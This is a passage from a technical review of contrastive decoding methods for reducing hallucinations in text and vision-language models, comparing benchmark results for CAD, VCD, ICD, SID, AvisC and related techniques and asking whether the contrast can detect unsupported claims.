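Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would choose B without the contrast and A with it. The source had already raised A's probability relative to B's, but not enough to put A ahead, and the contrast amplifies that change. In this example, any contrast strength above 0.12 changes the choice.

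CAD has no plausibility constraint, but its formula includes the full-condition probability as a factor, which is a partial substitute. With the probabilities that Li and colleagues give for "NetMessage", that token would score about 0.0001 at α = 1, while a token with probability 0.1 in both conditions would score 0.1.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models, with a strength of 0.5 for news summaries and 1 for tasks where the prompt conflicts with the model's memory. FactKB, a trained classifier, rated how consistent the summaries were with the articles. The question-answering tests were Natural Questions (NQ), where each question comes with a correct document, and NQ-Swap, where a random name replaces the answer in the document and the model has to give the replacement. MemoTrap asks for a well-known proverb with an unusual last word. The results for two of the models, in percent, were:

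| Test | LLaMA-30B, ordinary | LLaMA-30B, CAD | FLAN-T5 11B, ordinary | FLAN-T5 11B, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-DM summaries (FactKB) | 76.8 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| XSum summaries (FactKB) | 47.7 | 66.4 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| NQ | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| NQ-Swap | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| MemoTrap | 25.8 | 50.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |

The gains were mostly much smaller for FLAN-T5, which was instruction-tuned (trained on examples of instructions and good responses). Both sizes of FLAN-T5 lost accuracy on NQ, the only losses in these tests. Shi and colleagues attribute them to FLAN-T5's training data, which included NQ.

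One of their examples, a summary of an obituary of the Irish actor Mick Lally, shows the intended effect. Ordinary decoding produced "Westminister actor Pat Lally" and an age of 82, neither of which is in the printed text. With CAD, the summary instead named two television series that the obituary mentions.

### Noisy images, missing images and disturbed instructions

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the same formula to images in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) compares the model's outputs for the original image and for a copy with random noise added. When the researchers added noise to a picture containing a black banana, "black" became less probable and the model favored "yellow" and "green", the usual colors of bananas. Subtracting the scores from the noisy image is meant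 to remove such guesses, along with objects the model names because they often appear together in training images.

VCD uses a contrast strength of 1 and a plausibility constraint with β at 0.1. The main test, POPE, has 27,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, half of them about absent objects. Accuracy rose for all three models in every setting, by up to 5.8 percentage points. In the hardest setting, the absent objects are ones that often accompany the objects in the image. The table gives results for that setting on MS COCO images, in percent. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall that Leng and colleagues report.

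| Model and decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ordinary | 79.0 | 72.8 | 14.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VCD | 80.9 | 83.3 | 21.5 |
| Qwen-VL, ordinary | 82.3 | 72.6 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-VL, VCD | 84.3 | 82.1 | 13.5 |
| InstructBLIP, ordinary | 75.8 | 79.0 | 27.3 |
| InstructBLIP, VCD | 79.6 | 79.4 | 20.3 |

Only InstructBLIP hallucinated fewer objects here. The other two models answered "yes" more often whether or not the object was there, and their accuracy rose because they had previously missed many real objects. So a model can score higher on a hallucination benchmark while hallucinating more objects. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast, because the ordinary runs sampled from the whole vocabulary while VCD first discarded unlikely tokens. Later controlled tests call that effect into question.

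Yes-or-no questions also can't show whether the contrast harms longer text. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *ClearSight*, ran VCD on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and found a 5% drop on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Caption quality on the NoCaps benchmark also fell, by 19% in the paper's introduction and 45% in a later section. They argue that subtracting the language prior also removes what makes text coherent. The size of the loss is uncertain because the two NoCaps figures are hard to reconcile and they were proposing a rival method.

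*Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) introduces M3ID, which contrasts the model's distribution given the image with its distribution given no image. M3ID also aims to remove the language prior, but it strengthens the contrast as the answer gets longer, because Favero and colleagues found that the image influences later tokens less. The strength at token *t* is e<sup>λt</sup> − 1, where λ is the assumed rate at which the image's influence fades. If λ were 0.02, the strength would be 0.22 at token 10 and 6.4 at token 100. To keep obvious words, M3ID leaves the distribution unchanged wherever the top token's probability is above a threshold. For LLaVA 13B, it reduced the percentage of hallucinated objects in captions by 25%.

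Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image intact in both runs and changes the instruction in one. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put a phrase such as "You are a confused object detector" before the instruction. This made the model mention more objects that weren't there, such as a person and a fork in a picture of a dog. The subtraction is meant to remove these objects. On the random-object version of POPE with MS COCO images, InstructBLIP's accuracy was 80.7% with ordinary decoding, 84.5% with VCD and 86.4% with ICD. Because both runs include the image, ICD's contrast measures sensitivity to the wording of the instruction. A token could depend entirely on the image and show no difference between the runs, so ICD's success isn't evidence about the conditioning gap.

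The best way to damage the input varies by model and task. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Tsai and Chiu, 2024) compared adding noise, removing the image, using a very low-resolution copy, and editing the image to insert the object from the question. Editing gave InstructBLIP its largest gains on two benchmarks but helped LLaVA-1.5 only slightly on POPE. The changes that left the model most uncertain about the next token generally worked best.

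### Masked retrieval heads

*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a model with a copy of itself in which some attention heads are switched off. To choose the heads, Gema and colleagues hide a fact in a long text and measure how often each head copies it into the answer. They switch off the heads that do this most often, which are called retrieval heads. Without them the model should invent more, and subtracting the copy's predictions is meant to remove those inventions. Both runs use the same prompt, so DeCoRe also works when the source isn't a separate block of text that a program could delete.

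The strength of the correction at each token equals the entropy of the unmasked model's distribution, which measures how uncertain the model is, so a token with probability near 1 gets almost no correction. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, DeCoRe raised the FactKB score on XSum from 47.6 to 66.1, close to CAD's 67.2. On NQ-Swap it raised accuracy only from 60.6% to 66.1%, while CAD reached 74.2%. The smaller gain is consistent with masking removing only part of the source's influence. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count, DeCoRe lowered the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction from 70.2% to 68.4%.

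### Later tests on summaries and agents

*Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (Xu, 2023) tested CAD on summaries that answer a specific question, using eight models and a strength of 0.3. The two datasets were Debatepedia (debates) and PubMedQA (biomedical research). FactKB scores rose in 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, and the average rose from 32.7 to 38.1 on Debatepedia and from 89.1 to 91.7 on PubMedQA. Mistral-7B-Instruct did not improve on either dataset, and both FLAN-T5 models scored slightly lower on PubMedQA.

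ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording matches a reference summary, fell in 10 of the 16 combinations, including all eight with instruction-tuned models. For the largest FLAN-T5 model on the debates, FactKB rose from 33.9 to 43.0 while ROUGE-L fell from 18.6 to 14.5. Xu suggests that the reference summaries reword their documents heavily, so a summary that stays closer to the document matches them less. If so, part of the drop in ROUGE-L doesn't reflect worse summaries. But neither score measures whether the summary answers the question. CAD also slowed generation from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds per token, because it runs the model twice for each token.

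The gains depend even more on the model when it has to find its own sources. *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues, 2025) tested decoding methods on questions that require facts from several documents. The model either worked as an agent, alternating between reasoning and searching, or received a single passage from one search. The table shows F1, the word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, first for ordinary decoding and then for CAD.

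| Model and setup | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, agent | 19.5 → 28.5 | 43.1 → 51.8 | 10.3 → 11.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, one passage | 27.0 → 21.7 | 21.0 → 12.2 | 9.5 → 8.5 |
| Llama3-8B, agent | 34.7 → 27.0 | 54.6 → 51.4 | 11.7 → 11.2 |
| Llama3-8B, one passage | 39.5 → 37.8 | 35.7 → 29.7 | 15.0 → 13.4 |

CAD helped only the Qwen agent, and part of that gain came from better formatting rather than more accurate facts. A run stops if the agent doesn't follow a fixed format. On HotpotQA, CAD raised the share of Qwen's runs that reached a final answer from 47.9% to 74.5%. If the unfinished runs scored zero, the finished ones had an average F1 of about 41 with ordinary decoding and 38 with CAD. The additional runs that finished with CAD may have involved harder questions, so the lower average doesn't prove that the answers got worse. But better formatting could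 account for the whole gain on that dataset.

### Irrelevant and wrong sources

In the single-passage setup, the passage contained the correct answer for only 28% of HotpotQA questions, 19% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 8% of MuSiQue questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen had an F1 of 28.4 with no passage, 21.0 with the passage, and 12.2 with the passage and CAD. The passages probably distracted the model, and the contrast made the distraction worse.

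Shi and colleagues note that CAD changes nothing if the source doesn't affect the output, because the two distributions are then equal. With real irrelevant text, they rarely are. CAD multiplies any shift in a logit by 1 + α, so with α = 1 it would double the drop of 1.1 that Kukreja and colleagues measured for "Berlin" after an unrelated sentence about computers. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports the same weakness for questions about images. Contrasting with a single retrieved text at a fixed strength beat most earlier decoding methods when retrieval was good, but performed much worse as retrieval quality fell.

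When the source is wrong, CAD pushes the model toward the error. NQ-Swap counts an answer as correct when it repeats a false statement from an altered document, so it fairly measures how closely a model follows its source. LLaMA-30B's rise from 9.6% to 37.7% with CAD therefore also shows how much more easily a false document could lead the model to a wrong answer.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, explain the effect with the log-odds between a right answer *a* and a wrong answer *b*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the notation used here, the log-odds after contrast are

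$$\ell_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{degraded}})$$

If the source lowers the log-odds of the right answer, the term in brackets is negative, and a larger α lowers the log-odds further. To test this, Jiang and colleagues established which facts each model knew, then gave it correct or altered documents. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct answer with ordinary decoding and with CAD at a strength of 1.

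| Model | Wrong source, correct memory | Correct source, wrong memory | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 4.5 → 0.75 | 59.5 → 21.75 | 64.75 → 21.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 → 0.25 | 91.25 → 70.5 | 82.75 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 → 0.25 | 89.5 → 25.75 | 86.0 → 36.25 |
| Llama2-13B | 1.75 → 0.5 | 86.5 → 66.0 | 93.75 → 72.5 |

Most of the errors caused by the wrong documents already occurred with ordinary decoding. For example, all four models answered "Lyon" when given a text that named Lyon as the capital of France. The losses CAD caused with correct sources are more surprising. They come partly from answers of the wrong length, because the contrast also applies to the token that ends an answer. Llama3-8B correctly named Sudan as the country with the most pyramids but then kept copying from the document, which counts as a failure under exact matching. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too soon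 and shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland".

These results are much worse for CAD than the original ones. In *CoCoA*, Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025) found a similar pattern at the same strength. With Llama3-8B, CAD raised accuracy on NQ-Swap from 47.8% to 77.9%, but cut it from 85.7% to 40.2% on TriviaQA, where the source and the model's memory mostly agree. A fixed strength of 1 therefore looks like a poor default for these models unless the source is reliable and the model tends to ignore it.

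### Strengths that change from token to token

Several methods now set the strength of the contrast separately at each token. *AdaCAD* (2024) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, so the contrast is weak where they agree. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, AdaCAD removed most of CAD's losses but still averaged slightly below ordinary decoding for three of the four models.

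Two methods from 2026 switch the contrast off in some cases. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* returns to decoding without the source at steps where the two distributions barely differ, because the contrast can change the chosen word even when the source adds little. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* first predicts whether the source and the model's memory conflict, and uses ordinary greedy decoding if they don't. For images, *Contrast Where It Matters* identifies the visual evidence relevant to the question and builds the comparison image from it.

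CoCoA, a method from Khandelwal and colleagues, combines the divergence with two measures of confidence. In their tests, it raised Llama3-8B's average accuracy on six question sets from 60.4% to 71.7%. When Jiang and colleagues evaluated the same model on a different mix of tests, CoCoA lowered the average from 35.4% to 23.5%.

The algorithm called CoCoA may differ between the two papers. The formula in the CoCoA paper is a weighted blend of the distributions with and without the source, which can only give the source less weight than ordinary decoding does. This is hard to reconcile with CoCoA's 79.2% accuracy on NQ-Swap, where success requires following the altered document and ordinary decoding reached 47.8%. Jiang and colleagues list CoCoA's weight with an added constant, which lets the method give the source more weight than ordinary decoding does.

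Jiang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), amplifies the source's effect if the highest probability in the full condition is greater than the highest in the degraded condition. Otherwise, it moves back toward the language prior. When the source was wrong and the model's memory was correct, ARR raised accuracy to between 15.75% and 33.25%, so most answers were still wrong. On NQ, where the documents are correct, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 12 percentage points.

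No rule of this kind can be right every time, because the probabilities it uses contain no information about whether the source is correct. In the earlier example with candidates A, B and C, all three methods use the same six probabilities, but they don't all make the same choice. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.066 nats, or 0.095 bits. Both figures are below the 0.12 needed to change the choice, so AdaCAD keeps B. The top probability is 0.80 without the source and 0.50 with it, so ARR moves toward the prior and raises B from 0.50 to 0.54. CAD at a strength of 0.5 picks A, which is the right choice if the source is correct, while B is right if the source is wrong.

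### From better text to unsupported claims

According to *MAD* (2026), the image methods rest on the intuition that tokens grounded in the image have much higher logits with the clean input than with the degraded one. If this held for every grounded token and for no others, the contrast would identify unsupported claims as well as improve generated text. An average improvement in generated text doesn't show that the pattern is this consistent.

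One reason is that decoding can choose the right word even when the gap is small enough to trigger a false alarm, as in the earlier "Berlin" example. Suppose a single rival word has all the remaining probability, 0.01 with the document and 0.03 without it. CAD at a strength of 0.5 then gives "Berlin" a final probability of 0.994.

Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel out in an average. Suppose ordinary decoding produces 100 claims, 40 of them unsupported. The contrast replaces 20 unsupported claims with supported ones and 10 supported claims with unsupported ones, so the number of unsupported claims falls to 30. But a monitor that flagged every claim the contrast changed would miss half of the original 40 unsupported claims, and a third of its flags would be false alarms.

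Favero and colleagues found more direct evidence in captions written by LLaVA. As a caption went on, the image's influence on the next token declined and the number of nonexistent objects grew. However, both trends are averages by position in the caption, so they don't show that the invented objects were the tokens that depended least on the image. The image's influence might decline because the caption already contains most of what the image shows, while invented objects increase for some other reason. Favero and colleagues also point out that low dependence doesn't always mean hallucination, since the model can complete "Peanut bu" without the image. Settling the question requires labeling individual words or claims as supported or unsupported and comparing the gaps of the two groups.

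## Controlled tests of whether the contrast favours supported words

Contrastive decoding can work as intended only if the source raises the probability of supported words more than that of unsupported ones. Large image collections in which people have labeled the objects are useful for testing this, because researchers know which answer each image supports. Most tests on these images measured only the accuracy of the final answers, which can rise for other reasons.

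### Answering "yes" more often

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, looked for such reasons on POPE, the yes-or-no test of whether an object is in an image. They tested VCD and self-introspective decoding (SID), which Huo, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024). In SID's degraded run, the model keeps only the parts of the image it attends to least.

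On COCO images with randomly chosen absent objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding answered "yes" to 39.2% of questions, when the correct share was 50%. VCD raised the share to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the hardest questions about another image set, GQA, the model already answered "yes" too often, at 54.0%. VCD raised that share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. VCD increased "yes" answers in both tests but improved accuracy only where the model had been answering "no" too often.

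Subtracting the noisy-image scores makes "yes" more likely because noise makes "no" more likely. Given only the noisy image, the model said "yes" to 28.2% of the COCO questions and 41.3% of the GQA questions.

Yin and colleagues then built two substitutes that have no degraded run at all. One adds a request to answer "yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO images, in percent:

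| Method | Accuracy, random objects | "Yes" share | Accuracy, objects that often appear together | "Yes" share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 39.2 | 83.6 | 42.6 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 81.9 | 53.1 |
| SID | 87.9 | 42.4 | 82.3 | 47.9 |
| Request to say "yes" | 87.6 | 40.2 | 83.7 | 44.0 |
| "Yes" in close cases | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.6 | 50.1 |

The rule for close cases beat both contrastive methods here. Like them, it lowered accuracy on the hardest GQA questions, in its case from 80.9% to 76.4%. A gain on POPE is therefore poor evidence that a method uses the image better. The results with the substitutes don't rule out other effects of the contrast, though, since two methods can reach the same score for different reasons.

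Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured how far the contrast moved the log-odds of "yes" against "no" on each question that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes". A useful contrast would lower the log-odds for false "yes" answers and leave them unchanged for correct ones. VCD raised them by an average of 3.32 for false answers and 3.60 for correct ones. Ranking answers by how far the contrast lowered the log-odds separated false from correct answers with an AUC of 0.523 for VCD, 0.639 for ICD and 0.691 for SID.

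Even the two better figures overstate the benefit. SID also pushed both groups toward "yes", but less strongly when the object was absent. ICD pushed false answers down, but the two groups differed by only 0.11, while the median answer was 3.16 away from flipping. Adding a constant of 0.84 to the log-odds of "yes" on all 9,000 questions raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, while the best contrastive method reached only 85.9%. Bendre and colleagues chose the constant using the same questions they scored it on, which slightly inflates its accuracy, but fitting a single number carries little risk of overfitting.

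The push toward "yes" depends on how a method degrades the input, and on the model. ICD moved answers slightly toward "no". According to *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), models with no image at all lean toward "yes" on GQA questions, so subtracting that run should also favor "no". Shin (2026), in *BTS*, compared the two degraded inputs on the same 2,400 hard COCO questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B:

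| Decoding | Accuracy | False "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 83.6% | 141 |
| Contrast with no image | 84.5% | 125 |
| Contrast with a noisy image | 80.7% | 220 |

Removing the image had an advantage in this comparison, because Shin tuned the contrast strength only for that version. On LLaVA-NeXT, a later model, contrasting with no image changed 69 answers, all from "no" to "yes". So removing the image doesn't reliably avoid the bias.

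### Discarding unlikely candidates

The plausibility constraint can also raise scores without help from the contrast. In an example from Yin and colleagues, an image has no phone in it, and the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Random sampling gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With β at 0.1, the constraint discards any token with a probability below 9.12%, which removes "yes", so the model always answers correctly, as it would with greedy decoding.

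Sampling answers to GQA questions with the constraint but no contrast raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on random-object questions from 83.8% to 85.4%. VCD, which uses both, reached 86.6%. The constraint alone therefore matches a little over half of VCD's gain on those questions, and nearly all of its gain on the two harder sets (1.3 of 1.4 points and 1.2 of 1.3).

SID's gains are harder to attribute to the constraint. In tests by Huo and colleagues, VCD without the constraint scored 83.3% on random-object COCO questions, below ordinary sampling at 84.9%, while SID without it still scored 87.2%. They also found that SID raised greedy accuracy on the hardest questions from 79.3% to 83.3%, whereas Yin and colleagues found a drop from 83.6% to 82.3%. Both used LLaVA-1.5-7B and COCO images, but their greedy baselines differ by more than four points, so something else in their set-ups must differ.

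Filtering also accounts for gains in longer text. The table shows the percentage of captions that mentioned an absent object in Bendre and colleagues' tests on two newer models.

| Decoding | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD, sampled | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Constraint alone, sampled | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 22.8 | 29.4 |

In these captions, adding the contrast gave worse results than using the constraint alone. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing VCD's adjustments with random numbers of similar size lowered the rate from 57.2% to 51.4%.

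### What image noise does to the degraded run

Yin and colleagues argue that noise mostly makes the model leave things out, and doesn't bring out the hallucinations that VCD is meant to subtract. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B how many uncut fruits were in a picture, and its answer was four. As they added more noise, the answer fell to three, then two, then none. With VCD, the answer was still four.

This example is a single picture, and the paper calls the answer "four" a hallucination in one sentence and correct in another. The low shares of "yes" answers on noisy images are better evidence. They fit a model that answers "no" when it can't detect the object.

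The black banana example in the original VCD paper is consistent with this. A question that asks for a color can't be answered "no", so when noise hides the color, the model still has to give one, and it gives the usual one. Noise may therefore expose the language prior for an object's color but not for its presence.

### CONCOR: five options at one position

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, designed a test that avoids yes-or-no answers and uses the scores before any filtering. It pairs each of 2,000 COCO images with five object names, labeled A to E, and the model has to give the letter of the object that is visible.

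The four absent objects differ in how well they fit the scene. One image contains a backpack, a book, a phone and a knife, and the correct option is "backpack". The wrong options are:

- "person", which appears in 90% of COCO images that contain a backpack;
- "dining table", which fits the scene as a whole;
- "zebra", which almost never appears with any of these objects;
- "sink", chosen at random.

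Models often prefer certain letters, so Chen and colleagues ask each question five times, with each object appearing once under each of the five letters. They average each object's scores over the five versions and count an image as correct if the model answers at least three versions correctly. All scores come from the first position of the answer, where neither run has any preceding answer text. In a caption, however, an early change of wording can affect which objects the model mentions later.

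### The Contrastive Grounding Margin

For each option *w*, let ℓ<sub>full</sub>(*w*) be its logit in the full condition, and let Δ<sub>w</sub> be that logit minus its logit in the degraded condition. Contrastive decoding with strength α adds αΔ<sub>w</sub> to ℓ<sub>full</sub>(*w*). Let *g* be the object in the image and *h* an absent one. Subtracting the new score of *h* from the new score of *g* gives the margin after the contrast:

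$$M_{\text{CD}} = \underbrace{\ell_{\text{full}}(g) - \ell_{\text{full}}(h)}_{M} + \alpha\,\underbrace{(\Delta_g - \Delta_h)}_{\text{CGM}}$$

The last bracket is the Contrastive Grounding Margin (CGM). The equation has the same form as the log-odds formula from Jiang and colleagues, so a negative CGM means the contrast favours the rival. This can happen even when the correct object has a large gap, because the rival's gap may be larger.

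A positive CGM may also be too small to correct the answer. Suppose the correct option trails by 0.5 and the CGM is 0.39. At strength 1 the margin becomes −0.5 + 0.39 = −0.11, so the answer is still wrong. At strength 3 it becomes −0.5 + 1.17 = +0.67, so the answer is now correct. If these were the only two options, the probability of the correct one would rise from 38% to 47% at strength 1 and 66% at strength 3. Any strength above 0.5/0.39, or about 1.28, corrects the answer.

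Shin points out that when the plausibility constraint is on with β at 0.1, an option whose log probability is more than ln 10 (about 2.30) below the top option's cannot be chosen at any contrast strength.

Chen and colleagues calculate a question's CGM by subtracting the average gap of the four absent options from the gap of the correct one. The CGM can be positive even when the correct option falls further behind its strongest rival. Suppose the correct option has a gap of 1.0, its strongest rival has a gap of 1.25, and the other three have gaps of 0. The CGM is 1.0 − 0.31 = 0.69, which looks helpful, but if the correct option already trailed that rival by 0.5, it now trails by 0.75.

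### Results for four methods

CONCOR compares VCD, ICD and SID with attentional vision calibration (AvisC), which Woo, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (2024). SID and AvisC both leave the picture and the prompt unchanged and remove part of the image inside the model, where vectors called image tokens represent it. In CONCOR's runs with LLaVA, SID keeps the 100 of 576 image tokens that receive the least attention in an early layer. AvisC keeps only the tokens that receive unusually high attention and zeroes the rest.

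The two choices rest on conflicting findings. Huo and colleagues found that a model left with only the low-attention tokens did little better than guessing on yes-or-no questions, so they treat those tokens as uninformative. Woo and colleagues found that zeroing the high-attention tokens barely changed the model's predictions, while zeroing the others often left "yes" and "no" about equally likely. They call the high-attention tokens "blind" because those tokens seem to carry little information about the objects. The disagreement may come from where each method measures attention, since SID uses one early layer and AvisC combines the layers that attend most to the image.

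These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had an accuracy of 71.1% without any contrast:

| Method | Mean CGM | Images with positive CGM | Accuracy, strength 1 | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Accuracy, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | −0.029 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 62 | 100 | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.393 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 135 | 8 | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.279 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 288 | 81 | 77.2% |
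| AvisC | 3.254 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 255 | 15 | 87.2% |

VCD moved the scores in the wrong direction on most images, and tripling its strength made the damage worse. ICD's adjustments were small but nearly always in the right direction, so it gained from a higher strength. SID fixed about half of the 578 original errors, more than any other method. But on the images where it introduced an error, the correct object lost an average of 2.28 against the option that replaced it, compared with 0.35 for ICD and 0.81 for AvisC. These large losses explain why SID got worse at strength 3, although it stayed above the baseline.

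These results weaken the broadest conclusion of Yin and colleagues, that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucinations. On POPE, Chen and colleagues also found that AvisC raised the share of "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% for objects present in the image and lowered it from 8.1% to 7.0% for absent objects. A simple shift toward "yes" would have raised both shares. The original criticism of VCD remains well supported, at least at the moderate noise level that CONCOR uses.

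The accuracies in CONCOR are hard to interpret because the model samples its answers, so a contrast can raise accuracy just by widening leads that the correct option already had. If the correct option's logit is 1 higher than each of the other four, sampling picks it 40% of the time, and doubling the lead raises this to 65%. Greedy decoding would pick it both times. Without a greedy baseline, it is unclear in how many of the "errors fixed" the model had preferred a wrong option and in how many it had sampled one by chance.

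COCO's labels are also incomplete, so some objects counted as absent may be in the picture. Chen and colleagues tested whether this mattered by deleting 10% or 20% of the labels for 200 images and rebuilding the questions. VCD's share of positive margins stayed between 43.8% and 46.3%, and AvisC's stayed above 98%. VCD also had a negative mean CGM on samples from two other image collections, Open Images and Objects365.

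### Where the ordering changes

The ranking of the methods holds only partly on other models. The table gives accuracy at strength 1 and, in brackets, the share of images with a positive CGM.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 87.2% | 47.2% | 21.8% |
| VCD | 85.1% (60.8%) | 41.2% (33.9%) | 20.6% (40.9%) |
| ICD | 87.7% (83.3%) | 41.7% (42.4%) | 12.8% (5.6%) |
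| SID | 93.0% (97.0%) | 50.1% (75.1%) | 31.6% (88.3%) |
| AvisC | 91.0% (98.5%) | 71.3% (97.2%) | 39.8% (92.0%) |

ICD's results vary the most between models. It was reliable on LLaVA, but on InstructBLIP it usually favored the absent objects, and on the 13B version it did worse than VCD. This may be partly because the misleading instruction enters the two models at different points. On LLaVA it replaces the system prompt, which goes directly to the language model, while on InstructBLIP it goes only to the Q-Former, a module that condenses the image into 32 tokens for the language model.

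The Q-Former may weaken other contrasts as well. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference between InstructBLIP's runs with the original image features and with those features zeroed. They attribute this to the Q-Former's learned queries outweighing the image. That can't be the whole explanation, because AvisC, which zeroes tokens after the Q-Former, still had a clearly positive margin on both InstructBLIP models.

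On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SID was more accurate than AvisC. VCD lowered accuracy even though its contrast favored the correct object on average, with a mean CGM of 0.178.

### From options to single claims

All the models in CONCOR date from 2023 and have 7 or 13 billion parameters. Bendre and colleagues included models from 2025 in their caption tests, but those models are also small, and Bendre and colleagues did not measure the CGM. It is not yet known whether the same pattern holds in current large models.

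Success on single choices also doesn't carry over reliably to longer text. AvisC had the highest mean CGM of the four methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but when the same model wrote full image descriptions, 48.0% contained a hallucination with AvisC, compared with 46.4% with ordinary decoding. SID lowered the figure to 39.0%. Chen and colleagues trace part of AvisC's problem to the text it had already written. When ordinary decoding continued from an opening written with AvisC, its hallucination rate was 23.3%, compared with 21.3% when the opening was also written with ordinary decoding.

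A monitor can't compute the CGM, because it usually has only one claim and no way to determine whether that claim's gap is Δ<sub>g</sub> or Δ<sub>h</sub>. On the images that AvisC corrected, the correct object's logit was on average 17.44 higher in the full condition than in the degraded one, and its strongest absent rival's logit was 16.16 higher. The small difference between these gaps was enough to correct the answer, but judged on its own, the absent object would look strongly supported by the image.

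Using log-probabilities would remove the part of that rise that all tokens share, but the monitor would still need a threshold. CONCOR's scores are also for the letters A to E, so they don't show how large the gap would be for a word such as "backpack" in an ordinary sentence.

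## Tests of the contrast as a detector for text answers

By 2020, researchers were using this contrast to score finished text, several years before Bouke tested it on single sentences in RAG answers. The early scores agreed reasonably well with human ratings, but most of the tests didn't measure whether the scores could be used to detect one invented detail in an otherwise accurate answer.

### Table descriptions and news summaries

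Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, used the contrast to find flaws in training data. The WikiBio dataset pairs tables of facts about people with sentences that describe them, and 62% of the sentences contain information missing from the table. A model trained on such pairs learns to add unsupported details.

Filippova trained two models of the same design, one that writes the sentence from the table and one that is never given a table. A token counts as unsupported if the model with the table predicts a different token and gives the actual token a lower probability than the model without the table does. Suppose the table lists a person's profession but not their nationality, and the sentence says "is a french writer". After "is a", the model with the table predicts the profession, while the other model spreads its probability over many continuations, including nationalities.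 "French" is therefore more probable without the table.

This rule flags only tokens with negative gaps, while Bouke also treats gaps near zero as suspicious. The rule avoids one problem with deleting the source from a prompt, because the model without tables has learned to write without them.

Filippova sorted the training pairs into five groups by their share of flagged tokens, trained the model with each pair labeled by group, and then generated text using the label for the group with the smallest share. Human raters judged 66% of the resulting sentences faithful, up from 51% for the same model without the labels, and the sentences still covered 4.5 table entries on average. Sorting by word overlap with the table instead gave 76% faithful sentences but slightly lower coverage, at 4.3 entries. The contrast was evidently accurate enough to be useful for sorting training data, but Filippova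 didn't measure how often it flagged the right words.

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, applied the idea to news summaries and named their score CoCo. Their scorer was BART, a model they had trained to summarize articles. They warn that such a model may give almost every token a probability near zero when the article is empty, because it never saw an empty article in training. CoCo therefore masks only the parts of the article that are relevant to the summary's key words, mainly nouns and verbs, and averages the fall in probability over those words:

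$$\text{CoCo} = \frac{1}{|Y'|}\sum_{y_t \in Y'}\left[p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, s) - p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, s')\right]$$

Here *Y′* is the set of key words and *s′* is the masked article. CoCo subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore counts about 40 times as much as one from 0.01 to 0.0001, even though the second fall is much larger in logarithms.

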